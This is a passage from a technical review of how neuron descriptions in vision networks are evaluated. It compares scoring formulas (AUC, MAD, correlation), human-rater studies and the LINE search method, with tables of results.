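| 3 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.102 ± 0.020 | 0.149 ± 0.031 |
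| 4 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.228 ± 0.033 | 0.381 ± 0.043 |
| Average | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.157 | 0.232 |

Images that activated the neuron no more than ordinary ones would score about 0.001, and even MILAN's average is nearly 100 times that. With the 1% threshold, all the scores are higher and the methods compare similarly, though SAND's lead is smaller.

SAND's average lead over CLIP-Dissect is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The lead is clearest in layer 4, and the two methods are level in layer 2. It may come partly from SAND's list of phrases as well as its masks. The list is much longer than the 20,000 words CLIP-Dissect uses by default, so it is more likely to contain a phrase that fits closely. MILAN comes last in every layer, as it did on every network in CoSy's main comparison, despite a different generator and more varied prompts.

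As with MAD, the best possible score is lower for neurons that detect common things. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs, and 12% of the photographs contain dogs. At most one dog photograph in 12 can then be among the top 1%, and one in 120 among the top 0.1%. If generated dogs activated the neuron as much as photographed dogs do, the correct description "dog" would score only about 0.08 with the 1% threshold and 0.008 with the 0.1% threshold. A perfect description of a neuron that detects one rare object could score close to 1. The activation fraction therefore works better for comparing methods on the same neurons than for comparing neurons or layers. Like precision in general, it also favours specific descriptions.

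Srinivas and colleagues also show randomly chosen neurons with their top images and the images generated from SAND's descriptions. They find that the score is high when the generated images look like at least some of the top images. A low score can also show that a description fits the top images only by coincidence. For neuron 191 in layer 1, the description names something visible in the top images, but generated images of it do not activate the neuron strongly, so the neuron is probably responding to something else in the top images.

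## NeuronEval: a test of the scores themselves, and a ranking by human raters

CoSy, MAIA and SAND each use a different formula to turn activations into a score. A description can score well with one formula and badly with another, and the three studies don't establish which formula to trust. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the formulas with NeuronEval, a framework that expresses 18 scores and the evaluations of 19 earlier studies in one notation so that the same tests apply to all of them.

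### Two lists of numbers

NeuronEval starts from a set of images and two lists. List a holds the neuron's activation on each image, and list c holds 1 for each image that shows what the description names and 0 for the rest. A score is any formula that turns a and c into a single number. The labels in c can come from a labelled dataset, human raters or another model. In an evaluation with generated images, they come from the prompts, so an image made from the description gets a 1 and a control image gets a 0.

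Many evaluations are standard statistics in this notation. People who judge a neuron's top images measure recall, the share of strongly activating images that show the concept. SAND's activation fraction is precision, the share of images showing the concept that strongly activate the neuron. CoSy's AUC is called "Inverse AUC" because it measures how well the neuron detects the concept, whereas plain AUC in this framework measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activation. MAIA's gap between positive and neutral images is closely related to MAD.

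### Deleting half the labels, or doubling them

A description can be too specific, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, or too general, like "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A reliable score should be lower in both cases than for the right description. Oikarinen and colleagues imitate the two errors by altering c:

- In the missing labels test, they change each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, as if the description covered only half of what it should.
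- In the extra labels test, they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, as if the description covered twice as much.

NeuronEval rescales every score to run from 0 to 1 and counts the neurons for which it falls by more than 0.001. A scoring method passes if its score falls by this much for over 90% of neurons in each test. NeuronEval runs the tests in eight settings with vision and language models, on hidden and output neurons, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

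The table gives the results on real neurons for seven of the 18 scores. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts.

| Score | Where it is used | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People judging top images | 98.66% | 0.00% | 0.6722 |
| Precision | SAND | 45.73% | 99.81% | 0.8039 |
| Inverse AUC | CoSy, INVERT | 52.81% | 99.99% | 0.7569 |
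| MAD | CoSy; variants in MAIA and Singh and colleagues | 59.81% | 99.34% | 0.6952 |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.62% | 99.81% | 0.8140 |
| Correlation | Simulation, explained below | 99.41% | 99.92% | 0.8765 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Some work on language models | 87.83% | 60.26% | 0.6606 |

Only five scores pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Every score in the table that researchers have used with generated images fails the missing labels test.

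Inverse AUC, at 52.81%, and MAD do only a little better than precision, which doesn't change on average when labels are deleted at random. Precision still fell for 45.73% of neurons because some deletions happened to remove labels from images with high activations.

Deleting labels barely changes Inverse AUC when a concept is rare, because the mislabelled images are a tiny share of the negatives. For a simulated neuron that outputs 1 for exactly the images containing the concept, deleting half the labels lowers the score by p/(4 − 2p), where p is the share of images that contain the concept. The drop is 0.17 when half the images contain it, 0.0025 when 1% do, and 0.00025 when the share is 0.1%, as it is for a single ImageNet category. Adding labels lowers the score by 0.25 however rare the concept is, because half the images labelled as positive then don't activate the neuron.

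The mistakes in real descriptions may not be random. "Poodle", for example, covers a particular part of "dog" rather than a random half. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on output neurons of ViT-B/16 that stand for broader categories, by replacing each category with its largest subcategory in WordNet. Inverse AUC fell for 54.47% of neurons, compared with 51.58% for random deletions, and correlation fell for all of them in both versions, so random deletion is a fair stand-in for the real mistake.

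The experiment on known concepts scored every pairing of a neuron with a description from a list that includes the correct ones, and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. This measure is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one and near 0 for guessing. Correlation had the highest average over ten setups, 0.8765.

This experiment disadvantages MAD more than the other scores because it ranks all neurons together. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, MAD can score its wrong descriptions above the other's right ones. Of CoSy's two scores, MAD has the lower average but the better average rank among the 17 scores compared (8.8, against 10.9 for Inverse AUC), so it probably did very badly in a few setups and reasonably well in the rest. Correlation did not always score highest. On a network trained to recognise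 bird species, with hidden neurons that stand for named features of birds, it scored 0.8883 and Inverse AUC scored 0.8956.

### A neuron that responds to cats and dogs

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for any picture of a cat or a dog and 0 for any other picture. If cats and dogs are the only pets, the neuron's correct description is "pet". Suppose also that 0.5% of the control photographs show cats and another 0.5% show dogs.

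Every image generated from "dog" activates the neuron at 1, which is higher than the 99% of controls at 0 and equal to the 1% at 1. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995. Images generated from "pet" also all activate the neuron at 1, so the AUC is again 0.995. If half the images generated from "animal" show pets, that half scores 0.995. The other half activate the neuron at 0, which is equal to 99% of controls and lower than the rest, so they score 0.495. The AUC for "animal" is the average of the two, 0.745.

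The table also gives CoSy's MAD and, for comparison, the correlation on labelled photographs. Of these photographs, 0.5% show dogs, 1% show pets and 2% show animals of any kind.

| Description | AUC, generated images | MAD, generated images | Correlation, labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.995 | 9.95 | 0.71 |
| "pet" | 0.995 | 9.95 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 0.745 | 4.92 | 0.70 |

A description therefore scores worse on generated images if it is too general, but not if it is too specific. For example, "dog" is too narrow for a neuron that also responds to cats, but images generated from "dog" cannot reveal the response to cats.

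Few neurons respond equally to everything they detect, and when the responses differ, MAD and AUC can favour the narrower description instead of tying. If this neuron outputs 1 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, "cat" gets a MAD of 11.0 and "pet" gets 9.9. "Cat" also scores slightly higher on AUC, with 0.9975 against 0.995. "Pet" still has the higher correlation, at 0.99 against 0.78. A labelling method that maximised MAD on generated images would therefore tend to return whatever activates the neuron most and leave out the rest of what it detects.

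The usual human evaluation, which uses only the neuron's top images, has the opposite bias. A method that ranks first in such a study but behind other methods on generated images may simply write broader descriptions.

### Labels that a prompt can't supply

In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues explain why CoSy couldn't just replace AUC with correlation. With generated images, c has a 1 only for images made from the prompt. Control photographs that happen to show the concept get a 0, so the list is already missing labels. A metric that is sensitive to missing labels would therefore score a correct description too low.

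With 50 generated images and 50,000 control photographs, 500 of the controls for the pet neuron show pets and are mislabeled. The correct description "pet" then gets a correlation of only 0.30, the same as "dog". For a neuron that detects a single ImageNet category, only 50 controls are mislabeled, and the correct description gets 0.71. Changing the formula would therefore make correct descriptions of common things score low and still fail to separate "dog" from "pet".

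Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider scores like Inverse AUC and MAD desirable for evaluations with generated images, because the missing labels barely affect them. But they object to relying on such scores alone, and they propose several remedies.

One option is to measure precision on generated images and recall on natural ones, then combine the two into the F1-score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the pet neuron, "dog" has precision 1 and recall 0.5, and "animal" has precision 0.5 and recall 1, so both get an F1-score of 0.67, while "pet" gets 1. Huang and colleagues did something similar for language models, with another model labelling the natural text. For images, people could measure recall. They would only need to look at photographs that strongly activate the neuron, which takes little work and is what most human studies already do. SAND includes both kinds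 of evaluation.

Another remedy is to ignore the prompts and have a model label every image, including the controls. The generated images then only add examples of things that are rare in the photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest combining AUC with Inverse AUC, since each detects the error that the other misses.

### How far the criticism applies to CoSy

The percentages in NeuronEval don't transfer directly to CoSy, because the tests used labelled natural data and no generated images. NeuronEval's version of MAD also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the control activations, as CoSy's does. That division should help when comparing neurons with different ranges of activation, so CoSy's version may well score higher than 0.6952 on known concepts.

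However, it doesn't help with the bias towards specific descriptions. Two descriptions of the same neuron share the same control photographs, so CoSy divides both differences by the same number, and "dog" and "pet" still get the same score. The argument from this example doesn't require labelled data, and it applies to any score that compares generated images with a fixed set of controls.

MAIA's test is a partial exception, because its pooled prompts can lower the score of "dog" if another method noticed the cats.

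Oikarinen and colleagues caution that passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity passes, but its result on known concepts dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of the bird network's concept neurons, a shift with no functional importance. They also caution that the experiment on known concepts relies mostly on output neurons, which may differ systematically from hidden ones.

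### Simulation correlation and Linear Explanations

Correlation over natural images requires knowing which of thousands of photographs show the concept. Simulation gets this from a model. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for language models: a model reads the description, predicts the neuron's activation on each input, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Oikarinen and Weng brought the method to vision in 2024. Their predictor is SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, and the predicted activation is simply SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the image shows the concept. The correlation is

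ρ = mean of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) ÷ (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations and 0 if they are unrelated.

The choice of images matters as much as the formula. To save money, some studies take half the images from the neuron's top activations and half at random. For the pet neuron, with 25 images of each kind, the top half are all pets, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. "Animal" scores lower than "pet" only if the random half includes an animal that isn't a pet. If 1% of photographs show such an animal, a random sample of 25 contains none 78% of the time, and both descriptions then get a perfect correlation. This is why correlation fails the extra labels test with such samples.

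Researchers still use these scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts simulation to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vision network's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. The paper computes the correlation on five top-activating images and five random ones. Broad descriptions can score well this way, which may partly explain the paper's finding that standard measures of interpretability don't correlate with the score.

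Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 paper also introduced a labelling method, Linear Explanations. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and learns the sum from category labels or from SigLIP's estimates. Most labelling methods look for what the top images share, but Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, so it can include cats even if dogs activate the neuron more. Researchers can limit it to a single concept to compare it with other methods.

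### Asking people about more than the top images

Human raters can supply the labels instead of a model, but having them label every photograph is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that having three people label 50,000 photographs for one description of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduce this cost in two ways.

The first saving is in the choice of photographs. If a concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none, and the correlation is then impossible to estimate. The researchers use importance sampling instead. SigLIP guesses which photographs show the concept, and the chance of picking a photograph is proportional to

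|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|

with a fifth of the probability spread evenly over all photographs so that none is excluded. A photograph with ten times its normal chance of selection then counts for a tenth as much in the result. This corrects for the uneven sampling, and it reduces the number of photographs needed about 13-fold.

The second saving comes from handling mistakes better. In a trial with known answers, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of 50,000 photographs, one worker with that error rate would correctly mark 385 photographs and wrongly mark more than 11,000. A majority vote among three workers still leaves many errors. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and a prior probability. With a prior of 5%, two yes votes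 out of three give a probability of only 15%, even though a majority vote would record a yes. Three yes votes give 66%.

The prior can be the same for every photograph, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for each one. Using SigLIP's estimates requires fewer ratings but gives the model a lot of influence. Two yes votes raise a prior probability of 90% to 97%, but even three yes votes raise a prior of 1% to only 27%.

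In the main study, raters saw a description and 15 photographs at a time and selected those that showed the concept. The study covered 100 random neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, with five descriptions per neuron, 180 photographs per description and three raters per photograph. It cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes. In the 2025 preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues had reported a cut from $108,000 to $720, using 90 photographs per description and two raters per photograph. They estimated a 30-fold saving from the choice of photographs and a five-fold saving from the handling of mistakes, or 150-fold together. In the published version, they estimate these savings at about 13-fold and three-fold, or about 40-fold together.

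### Which methods the raters favoured

The researchers first ran simulation with SigLIP on eight methods to choose which five to test. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, had the highest correlations, 0.241 on ResNet-50 and 0.297 on ViT-B/16. MILAN had the lowest on both, 0.092 and 0.019, and the researchers dropped it along with Network Dissection. The ViT-B/16 comparison is a little unfair to these two methods, which are designed for a feature map but were given a single number copied to every position.

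The table shows the average correlations that *Beyond Top Activations* reports from the human study, with both kinds of prior. The standard errors range from 0.005 to 0.021.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
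| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. CLIP-Dissect comes second with either prior when the results are averaged over both networks. The order of the other three methods depends on the network and the prior, and it changed between the preprint and the published version, so the study doesn't establish how those three rank.

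The size of the lead depends heavily on SigLIP. The version of Linear Explanations in the study chooses its concepts by SigLIP's estimates, and the SigLIP prior then brings estimates from the same family of models into the scoring. With that prior, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 on ViT-B/16. With the uniform prior, where only the votes count, the lead is 0.008, well within the noise. On ResNet-50 it shrinks from 0.045 to 0.024, and the researchers don't find that lead significant either. They got much the same results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but this is a weak check on this dependence because SigLIP 2 is a successor from the same family.

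A test that doesn't use SigLIP for scoring gives Linear Explanations some support. The researchers repeated Bai and colleagues' test on unfamiliar photographs. For each category, the test picks the neuron whose description best matches the category's name and uses AUC to measure how well that neuron detects the category. Linear Explanations came first on CIFAR-10, with 0.787 against 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, and on CIFAR-100, with 0.746 against 0.733 for INVERT. On Places365 it scored 0.727, almost the same as CLIP-Dissect's 0.726. Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five methods, but by a smaller margin than the SigLIP columns suggest.

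All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. This is partly because the raters' votes were noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the raters reached 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 0.19 on ViT-B/16, while three of the authors reached 0.77 when rating photographs from the trial. It is also partly because some neurons don't match any single concept, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Descriptions of a ViT-B/16 neuron that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats have correlations above 0.5.

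### Agreement with the generated-image rankings

The simulation ranking agrees most clearly with SAND's test. On the last block of ResNet-50, both simulation and SAND's activation fraction rank CLIP-Dissect first, Network Dissection second and MILAN third among the three methods they share. MILAN was also last on every network in CoSy's main comparison. Because simulation generates no images, its result makes it less likely that MILAN scores low only because its phrases are hard to draw. But "similar patterns" may be as hard for SigLIP to recognise as for a diffusion model to draw, and the human raters did not assess MILAN's descriptions.

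CLIP-Dissect and INVERT score almost the same on ResNet-50, both in CoSy and in simulation (0.190 and 0.187). On ViT-B/16 the two tests rank them in opposite orders. INVERT's AUC was 0.11 higher in CoSy, but CLIP-Dissect scores higher in simulation, by 0.185 to 0.134, a gap of about nine standard errors, and the human raters also lean towards CLIP-Dissect. This would be expected if INVERT's labels are often too narrow, because a narrow label lowers the correlation but not the CoSy score. But the studies took their neurons from different parts of the network, so the difference may have another cause.

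MAIA and DnD both beat MILAN in simulation, as the MAIA and DnD papers also found, but neither beats CLIP-Dissect in the human study. The researchers attribute this to descriptions that are too specific, because they are based on the highest activations, and to uneven quality, including MAIA's occasional answer "Undetermined Selectivity". The first explanation fits MAIA especially well, because it searches for ever higher activations and so would settle on "cat" for the pet neuron that responds most strongly to cats. The researchers also ran both methods with different language models from the originals.

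## LINE: searching for descriptions with generated images, and a changed ranking

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) scores its candidate descriptions once and returns the winner. LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, gives the scores back to the language model, which uses them to propose a better description. They tested LINE with CoSy alongside three older methods: CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both scored lower than they had on CoSy in 2024.

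### Ten rounds of proposals

For each neuron, LINE works as follows:

1. It ranks the 1,000 ImageNet category names by how strongly images of each activate the neuron. The five best go on a scoreboard, along with five random names, so the language model also sees what the neuron ignores.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new description of one to three words.
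3. SDXL generates five images of it.
4. The neuron's mean activation on the five images becomes the score, and the description joins the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model sees the three best descriptions and proposes a summary of what they share. LINE scores the summary in the same way.

LINE returns the description with the highest score, so it returns the summary only if no other description scores higher. The language model's prompt includes worked examples of the reasoning it should use. In one, "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" score high, and the answer is "polka dots". Reasoning like this can lead to a pattern that has no ImageNet category of its own.

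Each image prompt specifies a realistic photo of the concept with a random camera angle, such as an aerial view, and random lighting. This should give more varied images than CoSy's fixed close-up template, but Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that for abstract descriptions the angle and lighting often overwhelm the subject.

LINE gives two reasons for scoring by the mean. AUC often reaches 1, and then the language model can't use it to determine which of two good descriptions is better. MAD needs a set of control images. But for a single neuron, the mean and MAD always rank descriptions in the same order, because the control images are the same for every description. LINE therefore searches for the description with the highest MAD, estimated from five images instead of 50, which makes the result even more sensitive to a single extreme value.

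### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues print the whole search for neuron 1255 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on Places365. The best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62), "parallel bars" (0.35) and "leonberg", a breed of dog (0.27). The random ones included "beer glass" (0.19) and "chocolate sauce" (0.06). The language model then made these proposals:

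| Round | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 3 the model reasoned that the top names were exercise equipment and had the use of weights in common. "Weightlifting" scored far above "pool table", and no later name had a similar score. In three of the ten rounds, the model proposed names that were already on the scoreboard. The summary was an attempt to combine weightlifting with pool tables, and it describes an activity that hardly exists.

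The search also missed better descriptions. In another run on the same neuron, shown in an earlier version of the paper, "weightlifting" scored 1.47, "gym" 1.91 and the winner, "strength training", 2.08. A network trained on scenes could naturally detect gyms, but in the later run the model concentrated on the shapes and materials of the equipment and never proposed "gym". When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20 rounds on the two Places365 networks, the best scores rose quickly until round 5 or 6 and more slowly until about round 15. Ten rounds are therefore often too few to find the best description the method could reach.

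About 25% of LINE's final descriptions come from the loop. The other 75% are ImageNet category names from the starting list, so LINE usually picks one of 1,000 fixed labels. When the list was cut to 100 randomly chosen names, LINE's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the network, and its MAD fell by 0.4 to 1.9. The loop then supplied up to 58% of the descriptions, but this made up for only part of the loss.

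### The rerun of CoSy

The new comparison covers 100 neurons in each of six networks: ImageNet and Places365 versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50, ViT-B/16, and DINOv3, a recent vision transformer that Meta trained without category labels. The average AUC across the six networks is 0.95 for LINE, 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for DnD. LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect is about 13 standard errors. In tests that compare the methods neuron by neuron, LINE is significantly better than each older method on every network, except that its MAD on the Places365 version of ResNet18 is not clearly higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

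Four of the networks also appeared in the 2024 benchmark of Kopf and colleagues, so the AUCs can be compared. The 2026 figures for CLIP-Dissect come from the earlier version of the LINE paper, where CLIP-Dissect's average over the six networks is the same 0.84.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
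| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Both older methods' scores fell on all four networks, but INVERT's fell about twice as much as CLIP-Dissect's. Each study sampled its own neurons, which could explain most of CLIP-Dissect's drops, since only the one on ResNet50 with ImageNet exceeds two standard errors. It can't explain INVERT's drops, which all exceed three. CoSy's code adds a little more noise because it reuses images when a description repeats and doesn't reset the random seed between new descriptions, so scores depend on their order.

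### How much the vocabulary matters

The most likely cause is the vocabulary. Kopf and colleagues had added dataset labels to both methods' vocabularies. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that these labels raised the scores, and they restored the default vocabularies to make the comparison fair.

The paper gives INVERT's vocabulary as the ImageNet category names, but nearly all the new labels it prints are broader terms, such as "bird of prey", "white goods" and "public transport". SDXL can draw many different things for a broad label, and CoSy penalises the label when the neuron responds to only some of the images. On the two Places365 networks, INVERT also has to use words for objects and animals to describe neurons that detect scenes. Its average score there seems to depend heavily on the set-up. It scored 0.54 and 0.51, close to chance, in the earlier version of the paper, compared with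 0.84 and 0.80 in the current one.

Restoring the defaults didn't make the comparison with LINE even, because LINE starts from the 1,000 ImageNet category names. CLIP-Dissect lost these same labels on the ImageNet networks. In the table, LINE leads the better of the two older methods by an average of 0.09 with their 2026 scores, but only 0.025 with their 2024 scores. This comparison is rough because the neurons differ, but it suggests that much of LINE's lead on these four networks would disappear if every method could choose from the same names.

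The older method, CLIP-Dissect, sometimes has the better list of concepts. For two neurons in the Places365 version of ResNet18, it returned "closet" and "attic", both with an AUC of 1.00. LINE's search started with objects and didn't reach the rooms. It returned "sweatshirt" (0.97) and "studio couch" (0.95), which are objects found in a closet or an attic.

Another reason DnD came last is a bug in how its code crops images for vision transformers, which Zaigrajew and colleagues found but did not fix. In the earlier version of the paper, DnD scored 0.64 and 0.63 on the two transformers but between 0.78 and 0.85 on three of the convolutional networks. Without the transformers, it would probably be only slightly behind INVERT. The bug doesn't explain why DnD scores so far below LINE, because the gap is also large on convolutional networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this gap to cropping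 in general, as they do for FALCON, and give "various perched creatures" as an example of the vague phrases that result.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues claim that DnD's labels have the highest quality on average. Both results can be right, because broad phrases score well when labels are rated against a neuron's top images but lose points under CoSy.

### Does LINE win by optimising the test?

LINE chooses the description whose SDXL images activate the neuron most, and CoSy then scores that description by how strongly its SDXL images activate the neuron. INVERT uses the same AUC formula as CoSy but applies it to photographs. LINE uses the same image generator as CoSy, and for a given neuron its score is also equivalent to CoSy's MAD. CoSy's score for a LINE description therefore partly measures how well LINE's search worked.

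CoSy generates 50 new images with a different template, so a description that won because its five images happened to activate the neuron strongly would lose its advantage. But new images from the same generator can't correct for that generator's biases. If SDXL draws ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, with a speckled texture that activates a neuron, LINE will find "ptarmigan" and CoSy will give it a high score.

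Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by running LINE's search with FLUX.1, a newer text-to-image model, while CoSy still used SDXL. They also scored the best name from the starting list, without the loop. The table gives averages over the six networks. Its last column is the simulation correlation with SigLIP, which measures how well a description predicts activations on photographs. The paper prints these correlations multiplied by ten, so its 0.47 for LINE is a correlation of 0.047.

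| | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, searching with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Best starting name, no loop | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best older method | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

The best older method is CLIP-Dissect for AUC and MAD, and DnD for the correlation.

With FLUX, LINE's lead in AUC shrinks from 0.11 to 0.09, and it keeps about two thirds of its lead in MAD. LINE still has a higher AUC than the best older method on every network, but on the Places365 version of ResNet18 the difference is only 0.01, and its MAD falls below CLIP-Dissect's (3.51 against 3.63). Sharing a generator with the test therefore helps LINE but accounts for a minor part of its lead.

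FLUX and SDXL may also share biases. Zaigrajew and colleagues observe that both tend towards stylised pictures, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces more photographic ones. Scoring all the methods with a third generator would be a stronger test. In one comparison on the Places365 version of ResNet50, changing the generator changed the winning description for 71% of neurons. The new descriptions were usually close in meaning to the old ones, such as "bookcase" for "bookshop", but the difference between a piece of furniture and a place is important for a network that recognises scenes.

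The FLUX experiment changes the image generator but not the criterion. LINE still searches for the highest activation, and CoSy still gives higher activation a better score. The row without the loop shows how much this shared criterion matters. Picking the ImageNet name whose images activate the neuron most gives an AUC of 0.90, which accounts for more than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model has proposed anything.

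### The ranking by correlation

LINE's advantage nearly disappears when descriptions are scored by correlation over photographs, which uses neither generated images nor CoSy's formula. LINE is still first overall, but DnD, which is last in AUC, is second and 0.006 behind, a gap of about two standard errors. On the two Places365 networks, DnD comes first, with 0.064 against LINE's 0.051 on ResNet18 and 0.057 against 0.036 on ResNet50. INVERT gets only 0.020 and 0.016, respectively.

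DnD probably gains because correlation penalises descriptions that are too narrow, and DnD's phrases tend to be broad. It probably also gains because it works from captions of whole photographs, which often mention the kind of place, while LINE begins with a list of objects. DnD's second place is not settled, since human raters in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues rated it level with or below CLIP-Dissect.

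The loop raises AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and MAD from 3.01 to 3.71, but it raises the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the best starting name has a higher correlation than LINE's final description. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that their score follows AUC and MAD, which are only weakly related to the correlation, and they suggest that searching for a high correlation might work better in practice. I think these correlations are the most informative result in the paper, because they mean that most of the loop's improvement in CoSy's scores doesn't help predict how the neuron responds to photographs.

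The correlations are all very small. A correlation of 0.047 means that a description accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. INVERT reached 0.187 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, but only 0.048 here on a network of the same design. One likely reason is that Zaigrajew and colleagues correlate activations with SigLIP's similarity between text and image, while Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. Similarity varies even among photographs unrelated to the description, which weakens the correlation. Rankings within one study are still informative, but the values from the two studies are not comparable.

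### Narrow descriptions

One neuron in the ImageNet version of ResNet50 shows how searching for the highest activation favours narrow descriptions. LINE's description was "ptarmigan", with a mean activation of 2.91, and "bird" came second with 2.80. With only five images for each, that difference is little reason to prefer the narrower word, and the neuron may well respond to birds in general. CoSy scores can't determine which description is better. "Ptarmigan" has an AUC of 0.99, but so does INVERT's "bird of prey", although a ptarmigan is not one. Even CLIP-Dissect's "juvenile" gets 0.95.

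LINE is designed to find what activates a neuron most strongly. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the paper that brought simulation to vision, reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its effect on the network, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best descriptions on LINE's scoreboard with "AND", the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, but AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. INVERT's formulas of up to three labels had an average correlation of 0.051, higher than LINE's single descriptions, but a lower AUC of 0.88. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single description as LINE's main output because joined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

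They also tested some descriptions by editing photographs. An image-editing model removed the described object from pictures that strongly activate the neuron and left the rest of the scene in place. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activation close to zero. This is good evidence that the object caused the response in those pictures, and it doesn't depend on SDXL. But the editing model sometimes left the object in or changed other things, and some edited pictures had a different resolution, which can lower activations by itself. The test also can't show that a description is too narrow, because removing a ptarmigan would also stop a general bird neuron from activating.

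### Lower layers, computing time and neurons with several meanings

In lower layers, LINE has the highest average AUC, and it is the only method that stays above 0.8 in every layer tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the loop makes up for a starting list of objects, which is poorly suited to neurons that detect colours and textures. The scores may not fully support that conclusion, because a name like "crossword puzzle" can score well for a neuron that detects only grids.

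The search is slow because it generates so many images. Image generation takes 88% of the computing time, the language model's proposals about 8%, and running the network under study less than 1%. Describing one neuron takes six to nine minutes on a data-centre graphics card. At the rate measured for the Places365 version of ResNet50, describing all 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer would take nearly ten days on one card, about ten times as long as with DnD.

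When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, LINE tends to converge on one of them. The language model builds on the highest-scoring description, so once "weightlifting" had the highest score, it proposed more gym equipment and didn't return to pool tables, which the neuron may detect separately. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest restarting the search with instructions to ignore what it has already found, but they have not tried this. They advise anyone auditing a network to report the whole scoreboard.

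The LINE paper's own results show why the top-ranked description can mislead. An earlier study had linked five neurons to the category "jeep" in a ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images. LINE described four of them as vehicles ("golfcart", "tractor", "pickup" and "limousine") and the fifth as "european fire salamander". DEXTER, a method that adjusts a diffusion model's prompt to activate a neuron, described the fifth neuron as "truck". Salamanders may activate it more than any vehicle does, but that wouldn't explain what the neuron contributes to recognising a jeep.

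## Monkey visual neurons: descriptions tested on a model of the brain

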